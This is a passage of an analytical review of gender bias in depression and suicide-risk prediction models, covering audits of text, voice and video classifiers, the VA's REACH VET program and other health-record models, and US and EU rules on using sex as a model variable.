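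The researchers counted two kinds of error. A valence error labels a negative post as positive or the reverse, and a salience error labels an emotional post as neutral. For the first nine tools, whose tests the researchers had registered in advance, valence errors were significantly higher for men in all 18 comparisons by sentiment, 43 of 45 by emotion and 115 of 144 by mood. Valence errors were never significantly higher for women. The language models also made more errors on men's posts.

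These significance tests treat posts as independent, but each user wrote about 12 on average, so the p-values are probably too small. Consistent results across so many tools are more convincing than any single test.

The tools made more errors on men's posts than on women's, whether the posts were positive or negative. A tendency to rate women's posts as more negative can't explain this alone, because it would lead to fewer errors on women's negative posts but more on their positive ones. Separate thresholds for men and women couldn't fix the problem, because the tools are worse at telling men's positive and negative posts apart.

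To measure the practical effect, Smirnov and colleagues calculate

k = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

where e is the error rate for women and e + Δ is the rate for men. The top of the fraction is the share of women's emotional posts that a tool labels correctly, which is women's recall, and the bottom is men's recall. So k is the percentage by which women's recall exceeds men's. On average across tools, it was 16% for posts tagged "lonely", 9% for "sad" and 4% for "annoyed". If a tool recognizes 60% of women's lonely posts, a k of 16% means that it recognizes 52% of men's.

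People make the same kind of error. In a separate dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, five annotators read each description and guessed the writer's emotion. Their majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's, a difference that is only just significant (P = 0.047). Smirnov and colleagues do not determine the cause of the gap. Tools trained on such annotations may learn the annotators' mistakes. Men may also put fewer signs of emotion into their writing, in which case no tool that reads only the text could close the gap completely.

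The audit is strong evidence about emotion tools but only suggestive evidence about mental-health classifiers. A tool that misses loneliness in men's posts might also miss depression in men, but tagging the mood of one post is a very different task from making a diagnosis based on years of posts.

### Interview transcripts

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compares two ways of detecting depression from transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. One was a RoBERTa model pretrained on mental-health text, then trained further on the interviews. The other was GPT-4o-mini, a large language model given a few labeled examples in its instructions. Neither predicted gender as a side task. The data included 23 women and 19 men with depression, and 62 women and 82 men without it.

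They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-depressed people the model does not flag. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it doesn't depend on how common depression is in each group. The false positive rates below are calculated from the balanced accuracy and recall.

| Model | Group | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Women | 0.725 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
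| RoBERTa | Men | 0.666 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | Women | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | Men | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The RoBERTa model correctly identified about 12 of the 23 depressed women and 7 of the 19 depressed men. The gap in recall, 14 percentage points, is smaller than its standard error of about 15 points. Junias and colleagues report highly significant gaps in balanced accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, but they compared 20 repeated trials on the same participants. Their test therefore shows that the gaps persist when the examples in the instructions change, but not whether they would hold for other people.

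Their fairness score also leaves out the gap in false positive rates between men and women. They call it equalized odds but calculate it as 1 minus the gap in recall, which measures only equal opportunity. GPT-4o-mini scores 0.93 out of 1, even though among people without depression it wrongly flagged 36% of the men and 23% of the women.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, seems to find the opposite. It tested five language models on transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences and compared their answers with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews, a much better standard than self-declared labels. The models were given instructions but no labeled examples or gender side task. All five classified depression more accurately in men, by 5 to 17 points. GPT-4.1 Mini, the most accurate overall, scored 0.91 for men and 0.82 for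 women.

Different rates of depression among men and women could produce the same accuracy figures. Only 81 participants had depression, and the paper doesn't give the split by sex. If 10% of the men and 19% of the women had it, the total would be about 81, and a model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate for men and 81% for women. So these results can't show whether the models work better for men or women. Recall by sex would help to settle this, but Zhu and colleagues break down only accuracy that way.

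In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models, with no gender side task, on transcripts of spoken answers in English, Spanish and Dutch. Participants described something they were looking forward to, in about 30 words on average. The effect of gender varied between models, whereas age made a larger and more consistent difference.

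### Voice and video

Voice reveals gender more readily than text does, so a voice model can easily use gender as a shortcut. *Manifestation of depression in speech* checks for this by comparing models trained on sex and age alone with models that used voice features. F1 for the depressed group was 0.16 with sex and age and 0.34 with voice features, so the voice models had learned more than demographics. The paper also cites earlier work in which some voice models had simply learned gender.

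The choice of model also affects how performance differs by gender. Hu and colleagues used data from the same 47 people for two uncorrected models that took gender as an input. The first did better on women, and the second did about equally well on women and men.

*Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers on video of clinical interviews with 18 men and 32 women during treatment for depression. One was a neural network that learns its own features from faces, and the other was a simpler model that uses measurements of facial and head movements. Neither had a gender side task. All the patients had a depression diagnosis at the start, so the classifiers had to detect whether each was still depressed at the time of the interview. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers would flag healthy people.

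Its fairness measure divides the lower group recall by the higher, does the same for false positive rates, and takes the smaller ratio. A value of 1 means the groups have equal recall and equal false positive rates.

| Features | Balanced accuracy | Fairness ratio by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the neural network | 0.583 | 0.741 |
| Facial muscle movements | 0.621 | 0.979 |
| Face and head motion | 0.625 | 0.796 |
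| Both sets of measurements | 0.634 | 0.802 |

A ratio of 0.741 could mean a recall of 0.60 for one sex and 0.44 for the other, or false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.30. Bilalpur and colleagues don't say which sex the model classified less accurately or which type of error produced the ratio. A poor classifier can also have a high ratio, since flagging people by coin toss would give a ratio of 1. The fairest model here is still weak, with balanced accuracy barely above 0.6.

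### Direction and size of the gaps

The table brings together the main comparisons. The measures differ, so only the two columns within a row are comparable.

| Audit | Material | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, white users | Tweets, 2017 data | F1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, users of color | Tweets, 2017 data | F1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Sherman and colleagues, first model | Reddit posts | Not named | 0.702 | 0.770 |
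| Smirnov and colleagues, "lonely" posts | TalkLife posts | Recall relative to men's | 1.16 | 1 |
| Junias and colleagues, RoBERTa | Interview transcripts | Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.666 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini | Interview transcripts | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Hu and colleagues, first model | Voice | F1 | 0.644 | 0.582 |
| Bilalpur and colleagues, neural network | Video | Fairness ratio | Direction not given | Direction not given |

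Text tools seem somewhat more likely to fail men than women. The best evidence is the TalkLife audit, which is far larger than the others and uses the writers' own labels. The two results in which tools did better for men are weaker evidence, because one may be due to chance and the other to different rates of depression. But no audit here is large enough to show which gender the tools fail more often when they detect diagnoses rather than emotions.

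Gender gaps show no clear difference between text, speech and video. The speech and video results come from about 50 people each, and even models tested on the same interviews can have opposite gaps. On DAIC-WOZ, Junias and colleagues' RoBERTa model had higher recall for women, while the single-task network in *U-Fair* had less than half as much recall for women as for men.

Most of the overall gaps between women and men are 10 points or less, much smaller than the 46-point gap among users of color. Few of the other audits could have found a gap like that. Bilalpur and colleagues had only seven patients who weren't white, and Junias and colleagues had three depressed Hispanic participants, too few to divide by gender.

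The audits leave out people who are neither men nor women. TalkLife lets users choose "nonbinary" or write in their own gender, but Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts from users who did so to analyze. Sherman and colleagues warn that good results for men and women could lead people to wrongly assume that a model works for everyone.

### Harm and its cause

An audit can show whom a model's errors affect. The RoBERTa model would miss 47 of every 100 depressed women and 61 of every 100 depressed men at the recall that Junias and colleagues measured. Whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm depends on what happens to the people the model flags.

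An audit of a finished model can't show that a side task caused the gap, because that requires knowing how the same network would have done without the task. The effect of the task on the gap in recall is

(men's recall with the task − men's recall without it) − (women's recall with the task − women's recall without it)

An audit of a network with a gender side task cannot show whether the task helped or harmed each gender unless the results are compared with those of the single-task version. Suppose the audit finds a recall of 0.65 for women and 0.55 for men. If the single-task version had a recall of 0.60 for both, the task helped women and harmed men. If it had a recall of 0.62 for women and 0.47 for men, the task helped both and narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10.

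Comparing a side-task network from one study with an ordinary classifier from another doesn't isolate the effect of the side task, because differences in data, labels and model design can easily produce gaps of this size. The existing audits do show that gaps occur in classifiers without a gender task, so a gap in a network with the task is not enough evidence that the task caused it.

Some audits isolate a different cause, the writer's stated attributes, such as gender. *HALF* (2025) describes a test for models that detect suicide risk in posts. A language model removes explicit signs of the writer's gender, ethnicity and age. The researchers then insert 18 combinations of these attributes and check whether the prediction changes. Any consistent change must come from the stated attributes, since the rest of the post stays the same. But a model could pass this test and still have lower recall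 for men, because the test doesn't vary the subtler differences in how men and women write.

The 2017 Twitter data could be used to test directly how the gender task affects depression classification. Aguirre and colleagues offer their balanced version of the data to researchers who accept a usage agreement. Researchers could train the multitask network on it with and without the gender task, from several random starting points, and report recall and false positive rates for all four groups of women and men.

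## Health-record screening tools and the rules on using sex as a variable

The audits covered research models and general emotion tools. Health systems also estimate suicide risk from medical records, mainly using coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* names the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente among the health networks that have used machine learning for this.

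No developer of a screening tool in use appears to have disclosed a gender side task. One could still exist, because public descriptions often leave out details of training. But the best-documented tool, the VA's REACH VET, began as a logistic regression, which has no shared layer for a side task to change. Adding a second output for sex would have left the risk score unchanged, because that output would have had its own weights.

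### How REACH VET chooses whom to contact

REACH VET has run across the VA's hospitals since 2017. According to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from the VA's suicide prevention office, researchers built the model with records from 2009 to 2011, comparing all patients who died by suicide in a given month with a 1% sample of those who survived the month. The first version had 381 variables. A penalized regression, which shrinks the weights of less useful variables, helped cut these to 61. They include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medications, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025).

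Each month the model scores every patient, and each hospital receives a list of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. A coordinator tells each listed patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient to offer help. Because the cut-off is a share of each hospital's patients rather than a fixed level of risk, the same score can put a veteran on the list at one hospital but not at another. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes the program as an addition to other ways of finding veterans at risk.

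The list misses nearly everyone who dies by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 and checked outcomes over the next 30 days. Recall in the table is calculated from the paper's miss rates.

| Outcome | Cases per month | Cases among the 6,276 flagged | Recall | Precision |
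|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide death | 179 | 3.4 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| Suicide attempt or death | 2,236 | 325 | 14.5% | 5.2% |

Even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2.8% for deaths, because there were 179 deaths for 6,276 places. The program was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some cases, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was small. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health-Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, by McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, compared veterans who entered the program with similar high-risk patients from earlier years. Veterans in the program had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. McCarthy's slides cite a later analysis that also found no effect on deaths.

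Equal opportunity is the natural fairness criterion because the list leads to an offer of help. But the number of places is fixed, so if the VA raised women's scores, each woman added would displace someone else, usually a man.

### Sex in the risk score

The first REACH VET model received the patient's recorded sex directly. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that "being male does have a positive value", which means that a man scores higher than a woman with the same record. Sex also interacts with marital status. The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom, found that the variables included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", with no equivalent for women. In simplified form, the score is

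log-odds of suicide = other terms + a × male + b × (divorced × male) + c × (widowed × male)

The variables "male", "divorced" and "widowed" each equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. This term adds b to a divorced man's score and nothing to a divorced woman's. The VA's director of suicide prevention told The Fuller Project that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide only in men.

With these terms, REACH VET applies different rules to women and men. It can do so more reliably than a network that infers gender from wording, but it depends on what the record contains. According to The Markup's *VA Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), the model does not account for whether veterans identify as LGBTQ+, although VA researchers found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

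### Women's risk factors and the VA's reply

The Fuller Project mainly criticized the model for leaving out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they experienced sexual trauma in the military. The VA said it had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but that it was not among the strongest predictors.

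Even if that answer is true, women may still be worse served. About 800,000 of the VA's 9 million patients are women. If their suicide rate is half the men's, they account for about 5% of suicides. A variable that improved only the ranking of women would therefore add little to overall accuracy, and a method that selects variables for overall accuracy could easily drop it. Sexual trauma is a risk factor for men too, though. If the reported rates hold for all patients, nearly 40% of those who report it are men.

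The model's weights were set in 2017 and may also be outdated. Nextgov/FCW cites VA figures showing that the suicide rate rose by 24.1% among women veterans and 6.3% among men from 2020 to 2021. If that change lasted, women's risk relative to men's would be 17% higher than in 2020. However, one year is weak evidence of a trend, since the women's rate is based on far fewer deaths than the men's.

The VA replied that the model prioritizes the people at highest risk, not men as such. This is a good defense if fairness means calibration, but not if it means equal opportunity, because the model could still miss a larger share of the women who die than of the men.

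In the published data, the male term doesn't appear to have kept large numbers of women off the lists. Women made up 7.0% of the people in McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation and about 9% of VA patients. If women account for about 5% of deaths, their share of places may even have exceeded their share of deaths. But these figures come from different periods, and they can't show whether the women on the lists were the ones most at risk.

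Separate recall figures for women and men would be more informative. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged unless the newsroom filed a formal records request, and Harris and colleagues don't divide their results by sex. Measuring women's recall from deaths alone would also be very slow. If nine of the 179 monthly deaths are women's, a recall of 1.9% means the lists include about two women a year who die within 30 days. Researchers would need more than ten years of data to distinguish a recall of 1% for women from 2%. Suicide attempts are about 12 times as common in these data, so they would allow a much quicker check.

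### REACH VET 2.0

The VA replaced the model with version 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Public accounts of the change don't mention whether it still uses sex as a variable.

Dropping the sex field might make little difference. In 2024 the VA was considering pregnancy, fibroids, endometriosis and ovarian cysts as new variables. A record of any of these is strong evidence of the patient's sex, so a model that uses them can treat women differently even without the field. That may be justified, because these conditions may themselves affect suicide risk.

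Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes the new model, an ensemble trained on records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 with 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors. The summary reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for women and men. The training records end before the 2020–2021 rise in women's suicide rate cited in the criticism. New risk factors can improve the ranking among women, but the model can't learn from these records about a later change in women's overall risk.

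An ensemble can include neural networks, so the new version could use a side task, but nothing in the summary suggests that the developers used one.

The VA's 2024 inventory of AI projects lists three other tools related to suicide risk. One searches the clinical notes of patients in specialist PTSD care for signs of suicidal thoughts. It resembles the Twitter network more than REACH VET does because it reads free text. Government Executive doesn't describe how developers trained the tool or how well it works for women and for men.

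### Models tested on past health records

Researchers have published more detailed results for models they tested on existing data. None of the papers below reports that clinics use its model, and none describes a gender side task.

*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study, with 25.8 million visits by about 3.1 million people in seven US health systems. Its data show how strongly the choice of outcome affects what a model can learn about sex. The table gives the share of visits followed by each outcome within 90 days and the ratios calculated from those shares.

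| Outcome and type of visit | Women | Men | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, mental health specialty | 0.71% | 0.55% | 1.29 |
| Suicide attempt, general medical | 0.33% | 0.34% | 0.97 |
| Suicide death, mental health specialty | 0.015% | 0.036% | 0.42 |
| Suicide death, general medical | 0.007% | 0.025% | 0.28 |

After a visit to a mental health specialist, women were more likely than men to attempt suicide but less than half as likely to die by it. The records that developers would use for training therefore show the same reversal as national statistics. Sex alone barely helps a model predict suicide attempts after general medical visits.

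*Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model trained on firearm suicides with one trained on suicides by any method. The firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold, but the general model was better at predicting firearm suicides at the highest threshold. Developers who could contact only a few people would therefore have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

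Shortreed and colleagues also found that a neural network predicted attempts after specialist visits only slightly better than a logistic regression with about 100 predictors (AUC 0.853 versus 0.848). The best ensemble reached 0.858. Side tasks are supposed to help most when cases are scarce, but the training data here included more than 68,000 visits followed by an attempt. A gender task would probably add little in records of this kind, especially if the network already received the patient's sex.

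The researchers describe their results as consistent across groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, meaning that complex models added little for any of these groups. The models may still have differed in accuracy between women and men.

Results from one health system may not hold in another. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, took a published model from the research network behind the 2023 study and applied it to 755,322 visits at a Massachusetts health system. The model's AUC was only 0.67 for primary care and 0.65 for mental health care. They then trained new models on the local data, all of which used sex as an input and predicted only suicide attempts within 90 days.

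| Model trained on local data | Primary care AUC | Mental health care AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| TabNet (best deep model in primary care) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| FT-Transformer (deep model) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Simple neural network | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The figures for mental health care are probably too high. Josselyn and colleagues divided the data by visit, not by patient, so one person's visits could appear in both the training and test sets. If someone visits a clinic ten times in the 90 days before an attempt, all ten visits count as cases, and a flexible model can learn to recognize that person's record. The models trained on primary care reached at most 0.81 on mental health visits. That may be a more realistic estimate, although the change of setting also makes the task harder.

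The study also checks performance by sex, but its primary care test set contains only 151 visits followed by an attempt. If these divide between women and men as all visits do, about 58 are men's. With an AUC near 0.80, the AUCs for women and men would have to differ by about 0.09 for the gap to be statistically significant. The required gap is larger still because the data include repeated visits by the same people.

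### A questionnaire model that doesn't use sex

Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, did not use sex as a variable. They studied 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 who had filled in an extended PHQ-9 at clinics of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. This version has 13 questions, including four that the standard version lacks, on depression in the past year, difficulty in daily life, recent serious suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts. The hospital gives the questionnaire routinely, but the statistical model that combines the answers is a research model.

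Over the following year, 433 girls and 116 boys had a first recorded suicide attempt, and girls' odds of an attempt were 3.81 times boys'. The model had an AUC of 0.80 overall, 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys. The difference in AUC was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the model works equally well for both. With so few boys who had attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so a real gap of 0.04 would usually go undetected.

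Leaving sex out also doesn't guarantee accurate risk estimates. Girls may give more worrying answers on average, which would raise their predicted risks. But if girls still attempt suicide more often than boys who give the same answers, the model will underestimate girls' risk and overestimate boys', whatever its AUC. To check for this, Tsui and colleagues would need to compare predicted and observed risks separately for girls and boys.

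### Shared and separate coefficients

Developers who want different rules for women and men can train two models, but each then learns from only part of the data. Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, tested a compromise called FAIR-PLR. It is a logistic regression in which the coefficients for group k are

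β⁽⁰⁾ + β⁽ᵏ⁾

The first part contains the coefficients for the largest group, which serves as the reference. The second contains the differences between group k's coefficients and the reference group's, so it is zero for the reference group. For example, if women are the reference group, severe distress has a coefficient of 1.2 for them, and the difference for men is −0.3, then the coefficient for men is 0.9.

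Training adds a penalty that pulls all coefficients toward zero. Differences between groups therefore stay small unless the data support larger ones, and where groups are alike, the model pools their data. REACH VET's "divorced and male" term also lets a predictor's effect differ by group, but FAIR-PLR allows such a term for every predictor.

The method also gives people in large groups less weight, so that each group contributes equally to training. If one group is nine times as large as another, each of its members counts one ninth as much. This changes little for women and men, who are about equal in number in the US population, but it matters more for small racial groups.

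The researchers used survey answers from 452,344 American adults between 2013 and 2023, not health records. The outcome was having thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year. FAIR-PLR matched or outperformed all the comparison models overall, and it narrowed gaps in AUC, recall and precision across groups defined by characteristics including age, race, insurance, rural residence and sex. This general result doesn't show how much women or men gained. Because the survey collected the predictors and the outcome at the same time, the model identifies people who have recently been suicidal, which is easier than predicting who will be.

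FAIR-PLR explicitly applies different rules to men and women, which a gender side task might do indirectly. Anyone can see how the rules differ by reading the model's coefficients, but the model requires each new person's sex as an input.

### Similar AUCs, different errors in predicted risk

A depression model for cancer patients shows why AUC by sex is not enough. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) used the records of 16,159 patients starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy in California to predict a depression diagnosis within a month. The best model was a penalized logistic regression with sex among its inputs. Adding a BERT model's ratings of patients' emails didn't improve its AUC of 0.74, and a model that used only clinicians' notes did no better than guessing.

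The AUC was almost the same for men (0.73) and women (0.74), but the model overestimated men's risk and underestimated women's. This is surprising because the model has sex as an input, and an unpenalized logistic regression with that input predicts the correct average risk for each sex in its training data. A penalty may have caused the errors by shrinking the weight on sex. They may also be due to chance, because the test set has only about 146 cases, roughly 55 of them men.

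Depression was diagnosed in 3.2% of the women and 2.2% of the men, or 2.7% overall. If the penalty removed sex from the model and the other predictors were distributed alike in both sexes, a predicted risk of 3% would mean a real risk of about 3.5% for a woman and 2.4% for a man. With a clinic's alert set at 3%, a woman would need almost one and a half times a man's real risk to trigger it.

Such an alert does not necessarily miss more depressed women than men. The next table uses bell curves like those in the earlier examples, with the gap between cases and non-cases set to give an AUC of 0.74.

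| Model, with one alert threshold of 3% | Women's recall | Men's recall | Women's false positive rate | Men's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex has no effect on the score | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Scores calibrated for each sex | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The curves are assumed, but the recall of 0.63 in the first row matches what de Hond and colleagues report for all patients at this threshold. In this example, the poorly calibrated model has equal error rates for women and men. If the clinic corrected the model's risks, it would find more of the depressed women but miss 46% of the depressed men instead of 37%. The clinic should make the correction if it wants everyone with a real risk above 3% to get an alert. To find the same share of depressed women and men, it should either leave the risks uncorrected or correct them and then set separate thresholds.

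A gender side task could move a model from the first row toward the second without changing AUC within either sex. The labels also complicate the choice, because women's higher rate of diagnosis may partly reflect a greater tendency to seek care.

### US rules on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, on grounds that include sex, race, age and disability. A 2024 regulation by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers automated and non-automated methods that support clinical decisions, so it would include a risk score that prompts a clinician to call a patient.

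The regulation doesn't ban sex as a variable, but it requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" sex or another protected trait. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital with a model like the first REACH VET, which uses sex from the health record, would have both duties.

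The rules are less clear if gender appears only in training. The general ban still applies, because it covers discrimination through a tool, however developers built it. But the regulation's wording doesn't settle whether the duty to identify tools applies. A network with a gender side task takes only text as input, so on a narrow reading it has no input variable that measures sex. On a broader reading, a feature trained to predict gender is a "factor" that measures sex.

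The narrow reading would oddly require a hospital to investigate a model that receives sex as an input but not one that infers it, even if both gave every patient the same score. Hospitals may also not know about a side task, since it isn't visible in the finished model. A careful hospital would ask the developer which labels it used in training and would compare recall and false alarms for women and men, whether the model receives sex or infers it.

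The regulation covers programs that HHS funds or runs, so it generally doesn't apply to the VA's own hospitals. Section 1557 itself, however, also covers health programs run by other federal agencies. Protection for transgender patients is weaker than HHS intended because in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity.

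### EU rules on sensitive data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) clearly applies to gender data used only in training. Adjusting a network's weights with a person's gender label is a use of personal data, even if the finished model does not take gender as an input.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include health and sexual orientation but not sex or gender. A label for depression or a suicide attempt is health data and must meet these conditions, while a label of "man" or "woman" needs only an ordinary legal basis. The developer must still show that the gender label is necessary for its purpose. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a French railway company that required customers to choose "Mr" or "Ms", and found that the company didn't need this information to sell a ticket.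 A developer who can't show that a gender task improves the model may also struggle to justify the labels.

Labels that identify transgender or nonbinary people are harder to classify. The Court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as sensitive, but it is not settled whether the same reasoning protects a label for gender identity. The answer may depend on what else the data reveal, such as medical treatment.

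The original 2024 text of the EU's AI Act separately allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Article 10(5)). Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, extends the permission to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them.

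This permission offers little support for a gender side task. Developers don't need it for ordinary labels of "man" and "woman", because these aren't a special category. It covers more sensitive labels only when they are used to detect or correct bias, so a side task meant to raise overall accuracy doesn't qualify. A side task meant to close a gap in recall might, but the developer would have to explain why less intrusive methods wouldn't work. Using sensitive labels only to check the finished model is easier to defend, because the model isn't trained on them.

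A developer can delete the gender labels after training, but the network's weights still reflect them, and a probe may recover gender from the features of any new text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case whether it is.
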